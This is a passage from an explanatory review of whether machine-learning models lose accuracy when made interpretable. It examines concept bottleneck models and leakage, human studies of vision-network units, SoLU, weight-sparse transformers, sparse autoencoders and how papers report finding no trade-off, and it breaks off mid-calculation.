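The intermediate results of a concept bottleneck model are named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays and to identify the same 200 species of bird. A first network uses the picture to predict concepts that people chose in advance, ten for knees (such as bone spurs) and 112 for birds (such as wing colour). A second, much smaller model predicts the grade or species from those predictions alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is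 only a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept, and the model will recalculate the grade.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, the second model learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first network's predictions. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising

error on the label + λ × total error on the concepts

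where λ determines how much the concepts count.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knee x-rays, the bottlenecks were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. They also needed far fewer x-rays to reach the same accuracy, as Dziugaite and colleagues' theory would suggest for a restricted model. On birds, the joint version made 14% more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the independent version made 37% more. Koh and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off overall but acknowledge some on birds.

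The last row is a better comparison because the ordinary network in it also learns from the concept labels used to train the bottleneck. With those labels, the joint bottleneck trails the ordinary network on birds by 3.7 points instead of 2.4, and its advantage on knees almost disappears.

Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy to judge whether the intermediate results matched the concepts they were named after. The joint model got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong. When they used a linear model to read the same attributes out of the ordinary network, it got 9% wrong.

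However, they had cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even one whose wings are hidden. A network could therefore get a perfect score for concepts by recognising a crow and then filling in the attributes of crows, which is the opposite of the order its design suggests.

When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the wrong concepts, the bottleneck model's accuracy rose from below the ordinary network's to well above it. The bottleneck model might therefore be more accurate in a hospital whose radiologists have time to check the concepts.

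### How accuracy leaks back in

The second model usually receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. To a reader, a 62% chance of red wings means nearly the same as a 64% chance. But the network could use such small differences to pass on other information, such as the length of the beak, an effect researchers call leakage.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) gives an example in which the concepts should be useless. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contain no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts is always no, so the second model should only be able to guess. It can do better when it receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, because how much a digit resembles a 4 depends on its shape. *Towards learning to explain with concept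 bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the probabilities preserve some of the structure of the original picture, whatever the concepts are called.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

H(label | yes-or-no concepts) − H(label | yes-or-no concepts and probabilities)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the yes-or-no concepts leave two species equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the probabilities shift the odds to 90:10, about 0.47 bits remain, so 0.53 bits have leaked.

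This definition also counts legitimate uncertainty as leakage. A model that is only 55% sure of a hooked beak should rely on it less, and passing on that uncertainty is useful and easy to understand. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) avoids the problem by defining leakage as a concept's predicted value carrying more information about the label than the true concept does. A noisy prediction that depends only on the true concept can't carry more information about the label than that concept.

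Forcing the concepts to be yes or no doesn't reliably stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. The bird model has 112 concepts, but eight yes-or-no answers would be enough to encode which of the 200 species a bird belongs to, since they can form 256 combinations.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that high concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. It proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label. A simple classifier given only the true values of those concepts should predict the label poorly. If it does much better with the network's predicted values, those values must contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. The test repeats this comparison with more and more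 concepts and averages the differences in performance.

Leakage makes Koh and colleagues' results on birds harder to interpret. Joint training recovered 4.1 of the 6.5 points of accuracy that the independent bottleneck lost. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since the joint model also predicted the attributes slightly better. But joint training lets the network change its concepts to suit the task, and the training loss weighted each attribute only a hundredth as much as the species (λ was 0.01, compared with 1 for the x-rays). Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, warn that results depend heavily on λ. Label and concept errors alone can't show how much of the recovered accuracy came from leakage.

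If the listed attributes don't distinguish two species, a bottleneck model without leakage can't reliably tell them apart. Its designers can add attributes, accept the errors or let other information leak through. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that restricting some models to the bottleneck can substantially reduce their accuracy. If a model loses no accuracy, its concepts may be sufficient, or it may be using leaked information and be less interpretable than it looks.

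### What people can tell about ordinary networks

Other researchers have measured how understandable ordinary networks are without changing their design. The same unit can score well on one of their measures and badly on another. For example, a unit that responds to fur matches a human concept, and people can easily predict which pictures will activate it. But it responds to dogs, cats and bears alike, so it scores badly on measures that reward units for responding to only one class.

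*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted how many different human concepts a network's units matched, based on the overlap between the image areas where a unit was active and the areas labelled with a concept. ResNet matched more concepts than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. This suggests that accuracy and interpretability rise together, although a network with more units also has more chances to match a concept.

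A network can become less interpretable, as measured by the number of concepts its individual units match, and remain almost equally accurate. In one experiment, researchers mixed the outputs of a layer's units by applying a random rotation, which loses no information, and the number of matched concepts fell. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), they retrained the later layers of AlexNet on mixed and unmixed outputs. Accuracy was 51.7% with the mixed outputs and 51.9% with the unmixed ones.

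Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied class selectivity, which is how much more strongly a unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the others. They added a term to the training objective that increased selectivity, measured accuracy on test pictures, and concluded that selectivity is harmful. This is plausible, because a network whose units each respond to only one class can't use the same fur detector for dogs and bears. But it is weak evidence that interpretability reduces accuracy, since a fur detector is easier to understand than a unit that responds to only one class.

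*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict which pictures activate a given unit in a network. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study included more than 1,900 people and covered 767 units in nine networks.

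Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks' own accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. ConvNeXt-B has 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier, but its units were no easier to understand. When participants saw artificial images generated to activate the unit, instead of real photographs, they did worse with the more accurate networks. With real photographs, most of the differences between networks were not significant, although the abstract suggests that modern networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy.

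The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main test, the two new pictures came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme pictures, scores dropped sharply. People had learned what the pictures that activated the unit most strongly looked like, but not how the unit responded to pictures in general.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another flaw. When they replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people still did better than chance because they could rule out the picture that resembled the weakly activating examples. In this baseline test, people were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original test, they were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. The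 transformer therefore improved more over its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so for their own test they first split each network's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Instead of choosing between two pictures, participants saw examples of a feature, then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new picture or described it in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four foundation models of the same size, pretrained for general use, scored between 71 and 80. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score.

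Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance don't trade off, because the two didn't correlate significantly on any of three benchmarks. But they tested only six models, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant. Every correlation was negative on two benchmarks, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77, and close to zero on the third. The study therefore can't rule out a fairly strong trade-off. Whether a feature responds to a small area or to much of the picture predicted interpretability better than performance did. DINOv3, whose training encourages features that respond to small areas, was among the most capable models and scored 79.6 for interpretability, so a capable model doesn't have to score as badly as DINOv2.

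### The claim that accuracy and interpretability rise together

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, report that more accurate networks are more interpretable. This seems to contradict the tests with people, but it uses yet another measure:

| Study | What it counted as interpretability | How it related to accuracy |
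|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | number of human concepts that units match | higher in ResNet than in AlexNet |
| Leavitt and Morcos | how far units respond to a single class | more selectivity was harmful |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | how often people predict what activates a unit | no gain with accuracy |
| Colin and colleagues | how well people locate or describe a feature | no significant relation |
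| Shen and colleagues | share of accuracy kept when predicting from a few concepts | rose with accuracy |

Shen and colleagues calculate their interpretability score without human participants. They convert the numbers a trained network uses to describe a picture into scores for a list of concepts, such as short phrases from a language model. They then set the smallest concept scores to zero and train a linear classifier on the rest. The interpretability score is the share of the network's original accuracy that this classifier keeps, averaged over different limits on the number of concepts.

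Accuracy is part of this score, which helps explain the result. These are their figures for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy from concepts | Share kept | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 81.46% | 78.72% | 96.6% | 15% |
| Swin-B | 83.61% | 81.88% | 97.9% | 11% |
| ViT-B | 80.58% | 78.50% | 97.4% | 11% |
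| ViT-L | 87.99% | 86.85% | 98.7% | 9% |

For ViT-B, predicting from concepts led to 11% more mistakes. With the same increase, ViT-L would still have kept 98.5% of its accuracy, because it made fewer mistakes to begin with. Most of ViT-L's lead over ViT-B in the share of accuracy kept therefore comes from its higher original accuracy. This score is also oddly high early in training, when a network can barely classify anything, because predictions from its concepts are about as inaccurate as its own.

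Shen and colleagues also trained networks further to score well on a version of this measure, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.4%. The extra training itself may explain some of the gain, because they compared the result with the network before that training. In one set of runs, accuracy reached 76.6% with no sparsity required and 77.1% with a little required. The "concepts" in this experiment were also unnamed directions that the network learned for itself.

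The table is more useful as a recent estimate of how much accuracy is lost with concept-based prediction, which is 1.1 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. On the bird photographs, Shen and colleagues reached 83.5% with 247 concepts, compared with 80.8% for ProtoPNet and 81.2% for the best published concept model they list. But they used ViT-L, a powerful network, and this comparison doesn't include ViT-L's accuracy without the concepts, so it doesn't show how much using concepts reduced accuracy.

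The loss on ImageNet may be small partly because of leakage. ViT-L represents a picture with 1,024 numbers, while the list for ImageNet has 4,751 phrases. Without a limit on how many scores it uses, the classifier could recover nearly everything in those 1,024 numbers, even if someone attached each phrase to the wrong score. Limiting the number of scores removes some of this information, but attaching the wrong phrases would still not change the accuracy. To find out whether "a sandpiper" describes what its score responds to, someone would have to test the phrase on people or on labelled pictures.

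## Can language models be made more interpretable without losing capability?

Researchers have made small language models easier to interpret, by some measures, without making their predictions worse. But in the best-documented case, the more interpretable model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Other methods need less computation, but it is less clear that the parts people can read account for those models' behavior.

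A language model uses the text so far to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its basic performance score is log loss on new text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feedforward layers process each position separately. The units in the feedforward layers have been especially hard to interpret.

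### Why a network might pack features together

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. The network probably uses this one unit for several unrelated features, though the cats and cars might have something in common that nobody has noticed. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in German. Units like this seem to be even more common in language models.

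According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this because they benefit from representing more features than they have units. A network with two units could represent three features like this:

- Feature A sets the two units to (1, 0).
- Feature B sets them to (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature C sets them to (−0.5, −0.87).

If several features are present, each unit holds the sum of their values. To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by that feature's number for that unit, adds the results and sets a negative total to zero. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, which become zero, so the network reads all three features correctly from two units. But if A and B are both present, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1.

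Suppose features A, B and C are each independently present in 1% of inputs. Two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of inputs, and a network that packs all three into two units makes errors only on those. A network that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would be wrong about C in 1% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, both networks would make errors on half of the inputs and packing would have no advantage. Packing therefore helps most with rare features, and language has a great many of them.

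In this example, the first unit responds to all three features and the second to two, so neither has a single meaning. If training packs features together because this lowers the loss, forcing each unit to have one meaning should raise the loss, so performance and interpretability would trade off inside the network.

### A new activation function

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to discourage packing by changing the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that the units apply. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, multiplies each unit's value by its share of a total:

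new value of unit i = xᵢ × e^xᵢ ÷ (sum of e^x over all units in the layer)

If four units have the values (4, 0, 0, 0), the first stays close to 4. If they have the values (1, 1, 1, 1), each shrinks to a quarter. A feature spread over many units is therefore weakened much more than a feature that uses one, which encourages the network to give important features their own units.

Used alone, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers then added a normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard spread, and this removed the loss of performance. With this step, models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size. They were better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no consistent difference across the other tests.

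To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text snippets that strongly activated a unit, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest responses. One SoLU unit, for example, responded to the word "die" in German but not in English. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 35% of ordinary units and 60% of SoLU units. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 units from each version, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

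The researchers later became more pessimistic about this measure because a unit's strongest responses reveal little about its weaker ones. A unit could respond strongly to German and weakly to ten unrelated things and still score well on it.

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that the normalisation step had restored performance partly by letting packed features back in. SoLU shrinks a spread-out feature, but normalisation scales it up again. Normalisation also cancels the division by the total in SoLU's formula, so the division has no effect on the network's final output. It does change the values the evaluators saw, which were taken before normalisation. Some features may therefore have become harder to see while still affecting the predictions. The team still considered SoLU a net gain because it let them understand more units than before.

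### Is there always a price?

Some readers concluded that making a network more interpretable must reduce its performance. Training uses an enormous amount of computation to make every unit as useful as possible. If the resulting network has more features than units, then a network of the same size with one feature per unit must leave some features out, so it should perform worse. Adding units wouldn't necessarily stop the network from packing several features into each one, because it could use the extra units to represent even finer distinctions.

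SoLU's loss of performance without normalisation fits this argument. But the argument applies only to a network of fixed size and design, so it doesn't rule out a different design that is easier to read and performs just as well for the same computation. The argument also depends on training already making nearly the best use of the units. If training doesn't, a constraint that suits the structure of language could lead to a better solution. Finally, a team could leave the model unchanged and use a separate method to unpack its features.

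### Setting almost every weight to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the connections between units instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code with most weights at zero, so each unit was connected to only a few others. This makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many units.

After each training step, the training program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The program also limited how many units could be active at once, usually to a quarter of them.

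To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. For each task, a second program looked for a small circuit that could do the task alone. It learned an on-off switch for every part of the network by minimising

loss on the task + price × number of parts kept

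The program looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, and froze each removed part at its average value. CORELS uses the same kind of objective for rule lists. The interpretability score was the average number of connections in the circuits the program found, where fewer is better.

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that had the same loss on general code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the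 closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then close nested lists incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a low count of connections, because the circuit helped them predict a mistake they hadn't seen. But they chose the three circuits they studied closely because those looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

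### What the smaller circuits cost

Gao and colleagues found that in a language model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both circuit size and prediction quality improved. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. However, Gao and colleagues report difficulty in going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny number by current standards, while keeping the models interpretable.

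Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The finding that circuits were 16 times smaller therefore comes from comparing models that had equal losses but used very different amounts of computation. If both used the same amount, the ordinary model would predict much better.

Sparse training is inefficient partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think they could make their method much more efficient, but they don't expect it to become as efficient as ordinary training. They hope to build sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in more capable models.

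Whether greater sparsity makes a model more interpretable also depends on how interpretability is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced each part's range of values with just two, effectively "on" and "off", and checked how well the circuit still worked. If it works well, a reader only has to explain when each part is on, not how strongly. Less sparse models, which have more non-zero weights, generally did better on this measure, though the results were noisy. Greater sparsity reduced the number of connections but seems to have made the strength of each signal matter more.

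### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the whole model does it. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained small two-layer models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuits often worked differently from the models they came from.

Drori used the program to look for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. It found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", took about ten parts. The program can therefore create a new ability by choosing which parts to remove, even one the model would have had no use for in training.

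Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the examples used to find the circuit were always of opposite genders, so the pronoun could be predicted either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test followed the second rule and got same-gender sentences wrong, so someone who fully understood one of these circuits would still be mistaken about the model.

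These results are partly due to Drori's method. Drori set removed parts to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for "he" or "she" would then have had about 100 parts. Gao and colleagues used averages and also showed that removing a circuit from the full model made the model much worse at the task. That is evidence that the model needs those parts, but they could still do a different job in the full model than in the isolated circuit. Drori concludes that the method for finding circuits is flawed and says this doesn't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile.

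*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training with a different measure, the share of individual weights that can be explained. It reports explanations for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. This would give a score of at least 99.9% to any model where only one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so the share of non-zero weights explained is much more informative.

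### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a way to unpack features without retraining the language model. In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An autoencoder takes the values of the units in a layer and turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths, typically 10 to 100 times as long, with most of them at zero. It then uses those strengths to reconstruct the original values. A common training objective is

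squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the feature strengths

A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. In the simplest case, with a single feature of true strength s, the objective is lowest when the autoencoder records s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, it records a strength of 1 as 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 as zero.

Researchers often compare autoencoders by their average number of active features and by how much performance the language model loses when the reconstruction replaces its real values. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. An autoencoder with 100 active features might raise this to 3.05, and one with 20 might raise it to 3.30. These invented figures would be two points on a trade-off curve.

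But this curve measures how faithful a post-hoc explanation is, because people can keep using the original model, which has a loss of 3.00. The reconstruction's higher loss shows how much the explanation leaves out. Only someone who uses the reconstruction in place of the original gives up performance for interpretability.

Having few active features doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every sentence in its training data could reconstruct the values perfectly with only one feature active at a time, but its features would be little more than a list of sentences. A less extreme autoencoder might replace "animal" and "brown" with "brown animal", "other animal" and "other brown thing". A brown dog would then activate one feature instead of two, but a reader would have to check two features to find out whether the model has recognised an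 animal.

Even a feature with a clear meaning can be active at many different strengths, which a count of active features doesn't measure. Gao and colleagues point out that a full explanation has to account for the strength or show that it doesn't matter.

Explanations built from sparse features can also misrepresent the steps between those features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a related method for tracing how features in one layer affect later layers. In a toy model whose workings were known, the method could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations, which gave the right outputs but left out the intermediate steps.

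### Building the features into training

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders to constrain part of a model that answers questions about pictures. An image network turns each picture into 256 patches, and a small converter, the only part that is trained, turns the patches into inputs for a language model. Kravets and colleagues added a penalty that is high when an autoencoder trained on text can't reconstruct the patches' values in the language model's first five layers. This encourages the converter to represent pictures with features that already have labels in words.

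As their interpretability measure, they took the three strongest features in each layer and asked another language model whether any of their labels described something in the picture. With DINOv2 as the image network and the smallest language model, the constraint roughly tripled the share of matches. Performance rose or fell depending on the combination of models:

| Image network and language model | Question answering (GQA) | Detecting objects (POPE) | Mixed tests (MME) |
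|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 2B | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 1,204 → 1,108 |
| DINOv2, Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 1,301 → 1,478 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 9B | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 1,446 → 1,381 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2 9B | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 | 1,509 → 1,301 |

The first number in each cell is the score without the constraint, and higher is better. Kravets and colleagues conclude that the constraint greatly improves interpretability with a limited loss of performance. That is fair for DINOv2, but CLIP, another image network, lost more than five points on two of the tests when paired with the larger Gemma model.

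Llama's gains may be partly due to a weak starting point. Without the penalty, Llama did worse at question answering than the much smaller Gemma model, and its values for pictures never came to resemble those for text. The penalty may have fixed a problem with the ordinary training, and better training without it might have produced similar gains.

The share of matches is also a lenient measure, because a feature labelled "cat" counts as a match even if the patch that activates it shows a sofa rather than a cat. When Kravets and colleagues checked the patches' locations with the smallest language model, the patch was in the right place 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP.

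The study's best evidence comes from changing the features. With DINOv2, adding the "dog" feature to the patches showing a cat made the language model describe a dog on the same sofa. On a scale from 0 to 2, such replacements scored 1.46 with the constraint and 0.06 without it, so the labelled features do affect the answers. But the language model still receives each patch's full values, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so unlabelled information can get through, much as it leaks through concept bottlenecks. And since the language model didn't change, the study can't show how much capability one would lose by being made interpretable.

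### Designs that might cost little

Sparsity doesn't always require more computation. Many large language models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of units. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single unit and removes its activation function. For each token, a gate picks a few units from a very large pool. Once the gate has picked them, the feedforward layer is linear, which makes it easier to analyse.

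Schug compared this design with ordinary feedforward layers and mixtures of experts, giving every model the same computing budget, and found that it predicted text at least as well as the others. Restoring an activation function raised perplexity, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Removing the activation function therefore made the layer easier to analyse and improved its predictions, which shows that interpretability does not always reduce performance.

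There is much less evidence that people can understand the result. Schug trained a separate four-layer model on children's stories and looked for tokens that led the gate to choose similar units. The closest matches for "dog" included "kitten" and "bunny", but those for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug didn't compare the design with an ordinary network on any interpretability score. The linear calculation also doesn't explain why the gate chose the units it did, so a reader would have to work that out separately.

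Tensor-network transformers go further and build the main calculations entirely from multiplication and addition, so that mathematicians can analyse several layers together. By one informal estimate, they take 15% longer to run in the worst case. But even supporters say they don't yet know how to define a feature or a circuit in one, so the networks might not be easier to interpret. Adding constraints to make them interpretable could slow them further.

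Some uses could still justify a much larger increase in computation. A network that analyzes medical scans is far smaller than a general language model, so a hospital might accept ten times the computation if doctors could fully understand the result. The same increase would be very hard to justify for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### Does quality conflict with interpretability in principle?

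In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the view that the best models must be uninterpretable, either because of how neural networks work or because of how learning works in general. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. He accepts that current methods may be inadequate but sees this as a reason to find better ones.

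This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that quality and interpretability are compatible. Researchers can inspect every weight in a network and repeat any experiment on it, which is access that biologists lack. But a system can be fully inspectable and still have no short description, and Suzuki and Wang's impossibility theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Biologists also understand many parts of a cell without being able to predict everything it will do. If our understanding of a language model turned out to be similarly partial, it could still be very useful, but nobody could read the model the way a judge reads a three-rule list.

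Potts also argues that interpretability research has improved models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network was responding to and used it to find a more accurate network. Researchers later discovered attention patterns that help transformers continue repeated sequences, which led to better designs for models that compete with transformers. As with New York's manholes, though, the better models weren't necessarily easy to understand.

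## Do most papers find no trade-off?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count, so there is no good evidence that most papers find no trade-off. Many papers report none, but they mean different things by this, and some of their results are compatible with a loss of several percentage points.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2018 Rudin made the opposite complaint, writing that, to her knowledge, all recent reviews and commentaries implied that the trade-off generally occurs. This may have been slightly too strong, since Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, had written only that methods for opening black boxes "sometimes" sacrifice accuracy for interpretability.

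Three years later, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey Rudin co-wrote, went further and said there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff". The quote refers to whole data projects, in which a team reads its model and corrects its data, but the survey makes much the same claim about fixed datasets. A lack of evidence for a general trade-off doesn't show that trade-offs are rare. The survey also concedes that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models. It doesn't equate sparsity with interpretability, but it says sparsity is usually part of the definition for tabular data. For that kind of data, it therefore accepts much of the shrinking claim, that making a model smaller reduces accuracy.

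For images, the survey cites six papers as examples of methods that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Two of them are on ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks, but both kinds of model were usually less accurate than ordinary networks at identifying birds.

The nearest thing to a count of papers is a count of datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) summarises an experiment on nearly 100 datasets and reports that 70% of the time, companies could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes the same experiment and concludes that interpretable models do just as well in most cases.

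The detailed results are less favourable. The best black box outscored the best interpretable model, which could have at most seven parts, on 69% of the 90 datasets, so the interpretable model did at least as well on only 28. The score was F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases, so the figure for plain accuracy may differ. Reaching 70% requires counting some losses as no sacrifice, and neither article states how large a loss it allows. The gap was small on most datasets and very large on a few, so the claim may be fair if losses of a few per cent are allowed. But the black boxes didn't include boosted trees, and adding them might have widened the gap.

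A count of papers would also have few studies to draw on. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that most benchmarks concentrate on general-purpose algorithms and leave out interpretable ones. Researchers also still disagree about the trade-off. *NeuroRule* (2026), which describes a method for evolving rule sets, says its results "challenge this trade-off". *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), from the same month, reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a GAM, and describes the difference as a real loss of accuracy. *Transparent AI* (2025) calls the trade-off a common perception and says the gap should be larger where the data have many dimensions or the patterns are subtle.

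### What papers mean by "no trade-off"

Some papers report no trade-off when they have found no statistically significant difference in performance. *Behavior Learning (BL)* (Ma, Liang and Li, 2026) compares a new interpretable model with ten others on ten datasets. One version of the model didn't differ significantly from the best of the ten, and it scored higher than a plain neural network. The paper concludes that the model is interpretable "without sacrificing performance". A non-significant difference alone can't refute any version of the trade-off, because a small study can easily miss a real gap.

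In other papers, "no trade-off" means that the gap was small enough to ignore. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap in Johansson and colleagues' pharmaceutical study as modest, on average below 5% in accuracy and below 0.1 in AUC. But a drop in AUC from 0.85 to 0.75 would raise the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 15% to 25%. If the measured gap is below the margin, it refutes the existence claim for that task at that margin, and with it the universal claim. It also refutes the best-known claim for the task, provided the black box was the best available. Someone with a smaller margin can still say there is a trade-off.

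A paper may instead show that a new interpretable model beats older ones. For example, Shen and colleagues' concept-based classifier was more accurate than ProtoPNet at classifying birds. Such results show that the older models had not reached the limit of accuracy for interpretable models, but they don't test the best-known claim, that black boxes are more accurate, unless the comparison includes the best black box.

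Finally, some papers report that accuracy and interpretability rise together across a group of models. Suppose four networks have accuracies of 70%, 75%, 88% and 90%, and interpretability scores of 3, 4, 9 and 8. The correlation is strongly positive because the first two networks score much lower on both measures than the last two. But only the last two are on the Pareto frontier, and choosing between them means giving up either two percentage points of accuracy or one point of interpretability. A positive correlation therefore refutes the claim that more accurate models are always harder to understand, but there can still be a trade-off among the best models.

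One can also keep the black box and explain it afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into predictors and measures how much less accurate they are than the black box. The gap was small on its datasets, which the paper takes as some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. This is a useful test of how much predictive information an explanation keeps, but it doesn't test whether a person understands the explanation or whether the black box reaches its answers in the same way.

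### What a gap of one point can prove

Suppose an interpretable model gets 84% of 1,000 test cases right, and a black box gets 85% of another 1,000 right. The standard error of the difference is

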